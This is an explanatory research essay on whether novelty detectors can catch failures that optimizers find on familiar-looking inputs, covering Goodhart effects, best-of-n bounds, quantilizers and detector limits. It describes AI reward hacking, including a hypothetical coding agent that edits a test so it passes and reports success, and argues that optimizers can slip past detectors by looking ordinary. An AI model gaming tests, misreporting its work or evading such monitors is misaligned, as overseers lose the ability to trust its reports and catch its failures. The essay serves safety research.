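# Optimizer-found failures on familiar-looking inputs, and what novelty detection can catch

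## Optimizers, training data and novelty detectors

Novelty detection means deciding whether an input is unlike the data that a system has already handled. In AI safety it serves as a safeguard: a system that meets something unfamiliar stops or passes the decision to a person, which researchers call abstention. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should flag them for a person. Novelty detection has a larger role in plans for AI systems that pursue goals on their own. The argument is that optimization should push such systems towards situations that nobody has tested, so their worst failures should happen in unfamiliar surroundings and be detected. This assumes that optimization selects unfamiliar situations,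 which is open to doubt.

### Optimizers and proxies

An optimizer is any process that searches many options and keeps those that score highest. A simple example is picking the best of a hundred answers from a language model. Planning is another example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent called PlaNet that generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and estimates the reward. Training is also an optimizer, though less obviously, since gradient methods never list the alternatives. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Goodhart's Curse* that gradient ascent still selects from some effective space of options, and that it follows and amplifies errors in the score just as an explicit comparison would.

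A proxy is a measured score that people optimize in place of what they want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers pick a proxy because it tracks the true objective over some distribution of behaviour they have in mind. In their example, a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars help to regulate a crowd of human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together when the cars drive roughly as people do. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a "base policy", where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely or never visits.

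Searching through many candidates can make a rare outcome almost certain. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant illustrates this in *Optimization Amplifies*. A single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4 (Garrabrant's figure, 0.006%, counts both tails). In a million draws, about 32 will exceed 4 on average, so the largest almost certainly will. Garrabrant stresses that any optimization has this effect, even without an adversary.

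### Novelty detectors

The training distribution assigns each possible situation a probability of being drawn as a training example. Its support is the set of situations with a probability above zero. A situation with a probability of one in a billion lies inside the support, although a training run of a million examples will almost certainly miss it. Such rare cases matter for safety. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2025) pointed out that failures too rare for random sampling to find can become much more likely once the distribution shifts.

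A novelty detector scores how much an input differs from a reference distribution and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The reference distribution is whatever data the detector treats as normal, usually the training data and sometimes the outputs of a trusted model. The task has several names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) brings five research areas, including anomaly detection and outlier detection, under one framework and sorts the methods by whether they use a classifier's outputs, a density estimate or a distance. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), makes explicit that all five areas start by defining what counts as "in-distribution".

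Suppose a warehouse robot trained on parcels with a mean weight of 10 kg and a standard deviation of 2 kg. A detector scores each new parcel by how many standard deviations its weight is from the mean. Ten parcels that the robot handles well score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.3, and four that it drops score 0.6, 1.5, 2.6 and 3.1. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases the detector flags, and the catch rate is the share of failures it flags at a given false-alarm rate. Both depend on the threshold score above which the detector flags a parcel.

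| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 1.4 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.55 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The dropped parcel with a score of 0.6 is the hardest to catch without needless stops. Suppose it weighs 11.2 kg and has a wet base. To catch it by weight, the robot must also stop for most of the parcels it could have carried.

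The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random failure scores above a random normal case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the robot's detector, the failure scores higher in 32 of the 40 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.80. That looks good, but the same detector catches only 50% of failures when it flags one normal case in ten, so the catch rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate is often more useful.

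Real detectors do worse as new data become more similar to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the simplest score available, the probability that a classifier assigns to its top prediction. This probability is misleading on its own, as when a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a 91% probability of being a particular digit. It is more useful when compared across inputs, and it separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, the AUROC was 0.80 against tweets but only 0.61 against weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

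A better novelty score would help only with telling new inputs from old ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) defines the best possible score as the probability of the input under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. By a theorem of Neyman and Pearson from 1933, no other score flags more of the new inputs at any given false-alarm rate. This ratio depends only on how common the input is under each distribution, not on where the model makes mistakes.

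Paplhám and colleagues then checked whether the difference matters in practice. They ranked fourteen methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, once by how well each told new images from familiar ones, and once by how well each picked out the images on which the classifier did worse than an ideal predictor would. On a set of 10,000 images with about fifty human labels each, the two rankings correlated at 0.18 when the new images resembled the old ones and 0.04 when they did not. When the task was to judge age from photographs of faces, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. Novelty detection benchmarks measure the share of new inputs that a method flags, but what matters for a safeguard is the share of failures it flags, and the two measures agree only to the extent that the new inputs are also the ones on which the model fails.

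### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Reward hacking, one of the two kinds of failure that dominate the discussion of optimization in AI safety, means scoring high on a proxy for the designers' goal without achieving the goal itself. In a well-known example that Ngo and colleagues retell, human judges rewarded a robot claw for grasping a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it.

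Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in how much they cover. In the first, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They proved that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, so we learn little about danger from knowing that a proxy is hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that this definition leaves open whether the trained policy does good or harm. Laidlaw and colleagues instead say that hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved.

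Work on language models that use software tools has settled on a more practical definition of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counts any high reward that an agent gets by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task. One experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) used the word game Wordle, with the solution hidden where the model could find it. Three frontier models played ten games in a row and kept their memory between games. They often needed several games to find the shortcut, and a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Two other models never used it in this set-up.

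Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes that held twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for before it opened the remaining chests. This differs from ordinary failure, in which a system acts incompetently in a new environment. Formally, Langosco and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization if the agent's path is more probable under a model of something that pursues a reward than under a model of a device, and the intended reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that they leave "low" undefined. They also list two necessary conditions: training must be varied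 enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy goal must correlate with the intended one in training but diverge from it afterwards. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), extend the idea from reinforcement learning to any system that learns.

Langosco and colleagues include a changed environment in their definition of goal misgeneralization, but a novelty detector won't necessarily register the change. In their maze with too many keys, every key, chest and wall is of a kind that the agent saw in training. Only the proportions are new, so a detector will flag the maze only if its score depends on proportions.

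### The argument from optimization to novelty

The case for novelty detection as a safeguard against optimizers runs as follows.

1. Optimizers search widely, and stronger ones search more widely.
2. The options that score best in a wide search are unusual.
3. Nobody has tested the proxy, or the model, on unusual options, so errors there survive.
4. The failures that optimizers produce will therefore look novel.

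If all four hold, a novelty detector will catch the failures. The first is nearly true by definition, and Yudkowsky adds that a more capable system, with more options to search, will find smaller loopholes. Laidlaw and colleagues support the third, since their proxies are considered good based on a limited range of behaviour.

The weak point is the step to the fourth premise, where "unusual" changes meaning. The option that wins a wide search has an unusual score, but a detector measures whether the input is unusual. The winning input can look ordinary, just as a winning lottery ticket looks like all the others. The third premise also combines options that the base policy rarely reaches, which lie inside the training support, with options it never reaches, which lie outside. Laidlaw and colleagues allow the proxy to go wrong in either case.

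Yudkowsky also worries that an optimizer may find the gaps in the safeguard itself, a problem that would apply even if every failure were novel. In his example, a young AI must serve whatever human brains want, under some formal definition of wanting. While it is unsure what the definition implies, it treats human protests as information and holds back. Later it scans a brain, resolves its uncertainty and concludes that people want heroin. The definition was wrong all along, but the AI no longer has the uncertainty that kept it cautious.

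### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The fourth premise looks stronger or weaker depending on how a proxy fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as any case in which optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper builds on four kinds of Goodhart effect that Garrabrant proposed earlier. The term is named after the economist Charles Goodhart.

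The extremal kind fits the standard argument best. Selection moves the system out of the region where people observed the relationship and into one where it no longer holds. Sometimes the cause is a model that was too simple. If the true goal is x − 0.01x³ and all the data lie between 0 and 2, the cubic term never exceeds 0.08 in the data, so x is an excellent proxy. But an optimizer that pushes x to 12 gets a true value of −5.28. A detector with the original data as its reference would easily flag x = 12. In other cases, the system or the measuring instrument behaves differently past some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits.

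Regressional effects can occur without moving to unfamiliar inputs. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, then selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a high error. In Yudkowsky's example, an auctioned item is worth $10 to everyone, but each bidder's estimate is off by a random amount, so the winner has probably bid too much. The auction and the winner are ordinary, except that the winner's error happened to be large. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

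In causal Goodhart, one of the remaining two kinds, someone changes the proxy without advancing the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades without teaching them more. In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own aims exploits the metric, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

A defender of the standard argument can reply that regressional error is mostly harmless, and Yudkowsky's discussion gives this some support. When goal and proxy follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, choosing the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high goal value, though the result tends to be worse than the proxy value suggests. The defender can therefore argue that disasters still require extremal error, which a novelty detector can detect.

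The reply assumes that errors are of similar size everywhere. Yudkowsky also describes a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five are worth −$20, with a standard deviation of $100. Taking the highest estimate selects one of the bad five about nine times in ten. The bad actions can be familiar ones whose values are poorly estimated, and a search over many options will find such rare errors without leaving the training data.

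Whether failures look novel therefore has to be checked against actual cases, and three kinds of failure count against the premise that they do. First, a model can be confidently wrong on a very common type of input. Second, familiar features can appear in a new combination. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent that had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level still ran there after the coin had been moved. Third, an agent can hack its reward on an ordinary task using ordinary actions, so that neither the request nor any single step looks unusual.

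## What it means for an input to be familiar

Whether an input is familiar depends on the data it is compared with. Under the definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, a photograph of a car is novel to a classifier of animals, because the animal data contain no labeled cars, but it is routine for a traffic camera. Yang and colleagues observe that most researchers use "out-of-distribution" to mean new categories of object. To define "novel," the builder of a novelty detector has to choose a reference distribution, what to judge, how to represent it, and whether to judge cases one at a time or in batches.

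### Four choices that can reverse the verdict

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that returns 29 where a test expects 30. The agent leaves the function unchanged, changes 30 to 29 in the test file, runs the tests and reports that they pass. Suppose also that a detector flags any behaviour that makes up less than 1% of its reference data. The frequencies that follow are invented.

The agent first learned to predict text from pretraining data that include a lot of public code. In 3% of the code changes recorded there, someone corrects a test and leaves the function alone, often for good reason, so the edit is familiar relative to these data. The company then paid programmers to record 5,000 demonstrations and told them never to touch a test, so the edit is novel relative to the demonstrations. Early in reinforcement learning, when the agent starts to learn from rewards, it tries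 the edit in one episode in a thousand, and the detector would still flag it. But the edit earns full reward, so late in training it appears in one episode in four, and a detector that uses recent episodes as its reference will accept it as normal.

Whether an input is familiar depends on the reference it is compared with. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in images taken during landing. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in an existing training set were taken from the positions and angles at which the researchers intended the system to work. The other 36% are familiar if the reference is that training set, but out of bounds if it is the intended flight conditions.

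Whether something is familiar depends on both what is being judged and what it is compared with. Compared with the demonstrations, the agent's request is familiar because the programmers fixed thousands of failing tests. Each of its commands is familiar too, since the programmers also opened files, changed numbers and ran tests. But the trajectory, the full sequence of steps from request to report, is novel because no programmer got a test to pass without changing the function. A detector could also examine the computation inside the agent, which may be unusual even when its actions are not. *Explanation Shift* (2023) defines out-of-distribution data, predictions and explanations separately, so the same data can be novel in one sense and familiar in another. The term "out-of-distribution" is even less specific in reinforcement learning, where, as *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework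 for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it could mean a change in the starting states, the observations, the workings of the environment or the rewards.

Whether an input is familiar depends partly on how the detector represents it. A detector that compares exact text would flag this trajectory and every other one, because no two transcripts match word for word. Images have the same problem. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that even ordinary test images almost never lie in the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. A detector therefore has to discard detail. Learned features might reduce the trajectory to "a test failed, the agent edited a file, the test passed", which matches thousands of honest repairs.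 A plain list of the files the agent changed would show a test file and no function, which matches none of those repairs.

Finally, a single case can look familiar when a batch would not. One edit of this kind is unremarkable compared with public code. Based on public code, we would expect about six such edits in a batch of 200 tasks, give or take two or three. The agent in late training makes about 50, which chance can't plausibly explain. Some properties apply only to batches. For example, Guérin and colleagues discuss calling a set of images out-of-distribution when a model's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen level, a definition that doesn't classify individual images. When they brightened small photographs in steps, a network's accuracy at classifying them fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, and nothing in the data determines at which step the images became novel.

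### Support, density and distance

Even after these choices, "unusual" can still mean outside the training support, inside it but improbable, or far from the training data in some feature space.

If the training environment makes test files read-only, the agent cannot edit a test there, so the edit lies outside the support. It lies inside the support if the files are writable, even if it has never happened. We cannot tell which is the case from the training data alone, so someone has to check how the environment works. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 5,000 per episode has a 37% chance of never appearing in 5,000 episodes, so its absence is weak evidence that it was impossible.

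Improbability is hard to define for continuous quantities, which have only a probability density. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that density changes with how people record the data. Suppose a warehouse handles cube-shaped parcels with edges spread evenly between 10 and 100 cm. No edge length is rarer than any other, but if the warehouse records volume instead, the smallest parcels have 100 times the density of the largest, so a detector that flags low density would stop the large ones.

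High density does not make an input typical. If each of a point's 10,000 coordinates is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the point will almost always lie about 100 units from the origin. The origin has the highest density, yet a sample will practically never land near it. A detector that checks for unusual distances from the origin would flag the origin itself, while one that checks for unusual averages of the coordinates would not. Li and colleagues see no obvious reason to prefer one measure over the other.

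They give a similar example about detail. If a data set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 dog breeds and only 10 cat breeds, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the breeds faithfully will rate every dog as more novel than every cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect cars.

Distance in feature space requires a rule for measuring it, and a common one is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a point is from the average, in units of how much the data usually vary in that direction. If z is the point, μ the average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together, the squared distance is

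D² = (z − μ) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)ᵀ

Suppose that the weight and length of parcels have a correlation of 0.9. A parcel one standard deviation heavier and one standard deviation longer than average has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0. A parcel one standard deviation heavier and one standard deviation *shorter* has a distance of 4.5. Neither its weight nor its length is unusual, but its distance is large because heavy parcels are rarely short.

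To apply this to an image classifier, engineers use the values in the network's last layer before the output as an image's features. They compute the average features for each class the network knows, and score a new image by its distance to the nearest average. This score can miss an input from outside the support if its features are close to those of familiar inputs.

### What detectors built on classifiers measure

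Li and colleagues argue that most novelty detectors measure the wrong thing, because they don't measure whether an input came from a different source. Feature-based detectors measure whether the input produces unusual features, and confidence-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to give.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 network learned to classify the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 95% test accuracy. The Mahalanobis distance was then used to separate these familiar images from photographs of dogs, and the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. It did not need the details that distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, so it did not learn them.

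To test whether a better measure of distance would improve detection on the same features, Li and colleagues built an oracle, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and novel images. They ran it on the features of four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On the harder sets of novel images, the oracle still could not separate the two groups cleanly. With features from a much larger network, trained on internet-scale image data, the error was still more than 5 points of AUROC. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate the groups better. But the oracle already has a large advantage over a real detector, which would not have examples of the novel images in advance.

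Much of the rest of the error came from features that carry no information about novelty. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the novel images to find those directions, and directions that worked for one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

Novelty detectors based on a classifier's confidence fail in two ways. First, a classifier can have high confidence on novel inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks. Second, a classifier can have low confidence on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and could take more than one label, so a network trained on ImageNet has low confidence on them even though they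 come from its training distribution. The AUROC for separating these images from novel ones was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three sets of novel images, a detector that used the probability of the top label caught about a third of the novel images at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The results on text are worse, but harder to interpret. BART, a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, was 96% accurate on test data like its training data. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, confidence-based detectors caught only about 5% of the sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. But those pairs pose the same kind of question, so BART may well answer many of them correctly, and letting those through does no harm.

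Another option is to drop the classifier and model the familiar data directly. But Paplhám and colleagues showed that the best novelty score also depends on the new distribution. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions of standard deviation 1, one for familiar data with mean 0 and one for novel data with mean 2. A detector with a perfect model of the familiar data flags points far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. If its model wrongly puts the mean far below 0, the detector in effect flags the highest values, and the AUROC rises to 0.92, the best possible. The wrong model does better here because most of the novel data lie above 0.

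### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which could explain why these detectors often work even if they measure the wrong thing. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis that deep networks detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A classifier scores each class by adding up evidence such as fur, wheels or wings. A novel object usually supplies less of this evidence for any class, so the highest score is lower and the detector flags the image.

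If this hypothesis is right, the detector should make predictable mistakes. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that covering part of a known object hides familiar features, which may cause a false alarm. By the same logic, a novel object next to a familiar one may go unnoticed, because the familiar object supplies all the expected evidence. The hypothesis also suggests that hiding novelty should be easier than faking it, because an attacker who wants a novel image to pass only has to strengthen the evidence for one known class, while an attacker who wants a false alarm has to suppress the evidence for all of them. An optimizer that benefits from passing the detector would therefore have the easier task, which is a problem for using the detector as a safeguard against optimizers.

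Later work mostly supports the hypothesis, though some of the tests are weak. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits had more trouble recognizing handwritten characters from other alphabets as novel than recognizing noise. This fits the hypothesis completely, but noise is less like digits than letters are by almost any measure, so a detector that worked in some other way would probably show the same pattern. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) provides stronger evidence. It reports that detectors that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose distinguishing features the network has never learned to represent.

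Lang and colleagues studied what happens as novel categories become more like the known ones. They trained networks on photographs of 745 bird species and tested them on species at seven degrees of relatedness, from close relatives of the known birds to organisms that are not birds. They trained the networks from scratch because an existing network might already have seen the test species. Networks tend to make confident mistakes on close relatives, a problem the researchers call the "familiarity trap". One example is a poisonous mushroom that resembles a known edible one.

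### Where novelty detectors do well

Lang and colleagues also found that, for the closest relatives, simple scores based on a classifier's own outputs worked better than the alternatives they tried, which measured distance in feature space or disagreement among several networks. No single score was best at every degree of relatedness.

Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, fitted a standard outlier detector to a classifier's label probabilities. They report better detection than earlier techniques, especially when the classifier is inaccurate. Their method assumes that a well-trained network gives no clear answer on novel inputs. Li and colleagues' network broke this assumption when it labelled dogs as trucks. The assumption is more plausible for many of the data sets that Diers and Pigorsch used, such as cars, cassava leaves and house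 numbers, because these have little in common with one another.

Detectors also do better if their builders know what kind of novelty to expect. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that without assumptions about which new distributions matter, no method can guarantee better results than chance. This is because, for any detector, some source of novel inputs could produce only inputs that the detector accepts. Li and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

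Broad pretraining also helps. On a hard set of novel images, a score based on the classifier's strongest output caught 15% at a false-alarm rate of 5% for a small network and 55% for the largest one that Li and colleagues tested. Other large networks improved partly because they had seen similar images during pretraining. Their pretraining data included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the "novel" images came, and detection improved sharply even though accuracy on the familiar images hardly changed.

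### Novel inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some failures. The examples below, from Guérin and colleagues, involve a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An unaltered photograph of a cat, labelled as a cat | An unaltered photograph of a frog, labelled as something else |
| Novel input | A heavily brightened photograph of a cat, still labelled as a cat | A picture of a dinosaur, for which the network has no label |

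A perfect novelty detector stops everything in the bottom row, so it catches the dinosaur but also needlessly stops the brightened cat. It lets the frog through. A classifier can fail on familiar inputs for several reasons. In his lecture on anomaly detection in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) listed four threats to a classifier: ambiguous features, unreliable labels, too little training data in the region, and a class that was missing from training. A novelty detector addresses only the last two.

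Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector by giving it the true origin of every image, and combined two network designs with 27 sets of novel images. In the 18 combinations where the novel images belonged to unseen classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. When the novel images were altered or adversarial versions of familiar ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

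The share of errors that a novelty detector can catch shrinks as novel inputs become rarer. Suppose a classifier is right on 94% of familiar inputs and always wrong on novel ones, and receives 20,000 inputs. If half of them are novel, a perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. If only 1% are novel, the same classifier makes 200 errors on novel inputs and 1,188 on familiar ones, so the detector catches 14%.

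Some of the missed errors are on the training data. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks mislabeled 127 of its 50,000 training images. A perfect novelty detector has to accept all 127, because the network has already seen them. Guérin and colleagues suggest removing such images from the reference distribution, so that it contains only examples the network gets right. When they did this with a simple detector, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no increase in needless rejections.

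## How selection finds rare errors without leaving the training data

A mistake that a model makes in one ordinary case out of ten thousand does little harm if cases arrive at random. It can do much more harm when an optimizer picks the highest-scoring option, because an option may score highest by mistake. The simplest such optimizer is best-of-n sampling, which draws n options from the reference distribution and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. OpenAI reports that WebGPT, a language model that browses the web to answer questions, did better by picking the best of 64 answers than after reinforcement learning. Best-of-n only returns samples from the reference distribution, so it cannot leave that distribution's support.

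### How far selection can amplify a rare error

Suppose a fraction ε of the reference distribution is bad options, such as wrong answers that fool the grader. We can then calculate an upper bound on the chance that the selected option is bad.

1. A single draw avoids the bad options with probability 1 − ε.
2. All n independent draws avoid them with probability (1 − ε)^n.
3. At least one draw is therefore bad with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The winner can be bad only if this happens, so its chance of being bad is no higher.
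4. The chance that at least one of n events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ nε.

The chance of selecting a bad option reaches the ceiling in step 3 when every bad option outscores every good one. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the ceiling is 0.1% for the best of 10 options, 9.5% for the best of 1,000, and 63% for the best of 10,000. Selecting the best of n options makes any option at most n times as likely, so an option that the reference distribution never produces still has no chance of being selected.

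A proxy that is nearly always right can still do badly under this kind of search. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's answers are hacks, which have zero quality but get the top score. The quality of the other answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy ranks them perfectly. If the proxy picks the top-scoring answer out of n, the average quality of its pick is 0.999^n × n/(n + 1).

| Options drawn (n) | Chance that the winner is a hack | Average quality of the winner |
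|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that this shape is typical. As n grows, the average true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. They compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, and propose estimating the turning point from samples with both proxy and true scores, then stopping there. In the table, that means stopping at n = 31. This limits the number of hacks but does not identify them.

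### Quantilizers

Selection can't raise any probability by more than a factor of n, so a designer who limits n also limits the harm, without needing to know which options are harmful. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a similar idea to design an agent she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem using the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

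A q-quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by their proxy scores and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, each option in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely and the rest become impossible. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so expected damage is at most 1/q times what it was under the base distribution, provided damage is never negative. Suppose the human traders the agent imitates cause $1 million of damage in one trade out of 10,000, or $100 per trade on average. A 0.1-quantilizer then causes expected damage of at most $1,000 per trade, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $10,000. These limits hold even if the damaging trades look completely normal.

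Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee. If a strategy makes any option more than 1/q times as likely, all the hidden cost could lie in that option. If it takes an option that the base distribution never produces, the cost has no limit.

The guarantee assumes that options can be much worse than the proxy suggests but not much better. Otherwise, a few hugely beneficial options could hide frequent harm in the base distribution's average, and a quantilizer might discard the benefits and keep the harm. The guarantee also assumes that the demonstrations are good on average. *when to use quantilization* explains this by comparing the designer to a teacher, who may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes he often makes himself.

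The guarantee weakens quickly over a sequence of decisions. An agent that quantilizes 20 decisions separately, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence 10^20 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The guarantee then puts practically no limit on harm that takes 20 fairly common steps. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids the problem but requires a base distribution of whole plans.

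Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one task, a hopping robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers got a higher true reward than the reinforcement learning agent on all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the conditions of the guarantee.

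### What a detector can catch after selection

The same bound limits novelty detectors. A detector with a false-alarm rate of f flags a set of options that has probability f under the reference distribution, so with f in place of ε, the winner of best-of-n lies in that set with probability at most 1 − (1 − f)^n, which is at most nf. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector can flag at most 6.2% of best-of-64 winners. If half of those winners were hacks, it could catch at most about 12% of the hacks, whatever it measured. The limit matters less when failures are rare or n is large. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the bound would allow a detector to flag nearly every winner of best-of-1,000.

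How many failures a detector catches depends on how novelty relates to error. Suppose that an option's novelty score is independent of both its true value and its proxy error. Selecting by proxy score then doesn't favour novel or familiar options, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of f flags a share f of the winners, and a share f of the failures among them. Its catch rate equals its false-alarm rate, and its AUROC is 0.5. In the table above, 63% of the winners at n = 1,000 are hacks, and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch 1% of them. This result requires novelty to be independent of true value as well as error, because if the most valuable options tend to look unusual, selection will favour unusual options.

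Novelty and error are probably not independent when the proxy is a learned model, because the model had fewer examples of unusual options to learn from. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason when it makes the standard argument that optimization leads to novel inputs. Even a moderate relationship between novelty and error helps the detector a lot. Suppose the true value and the proxy error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, except that the error's standard deviation is 2 on the 1% of options that the detector flags. A quantilizer that picks from the top 0.1% by proxy score will then pick a flagged option 23% of the time. If the error's standard deviation on flagged options is 3, it will do so 65% of the time.

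But Wang and colleagues also describe failures that don't depend on sparse data. An evaluator reduces many behaviours to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same. If the fabricated arguments follow a textbook style while honest attempts are rambling, the fabricated ones will look more typical, and the detector's catch rate will fall below f.

### An experiment with a novelty penalty

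In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found that many hacks look unusual, at least to a suitable detector. They had a small language model answer school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, and used a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences, to pick the best of up to 512 answers. As the number of answers grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. They trained another network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the same language model. If this network reproduced an answer's features badly, they treated the answer as unusual and lowered its score accordingly. With this penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%.

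All the answers came from the same language model, so none of them lay outside the support. They differed only in how typical they were, which was enough for the penalty to reduce the hacking. The features also mattered. When the network had to reproduce the features of a randomly initialized network, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9% at any penalty strength.

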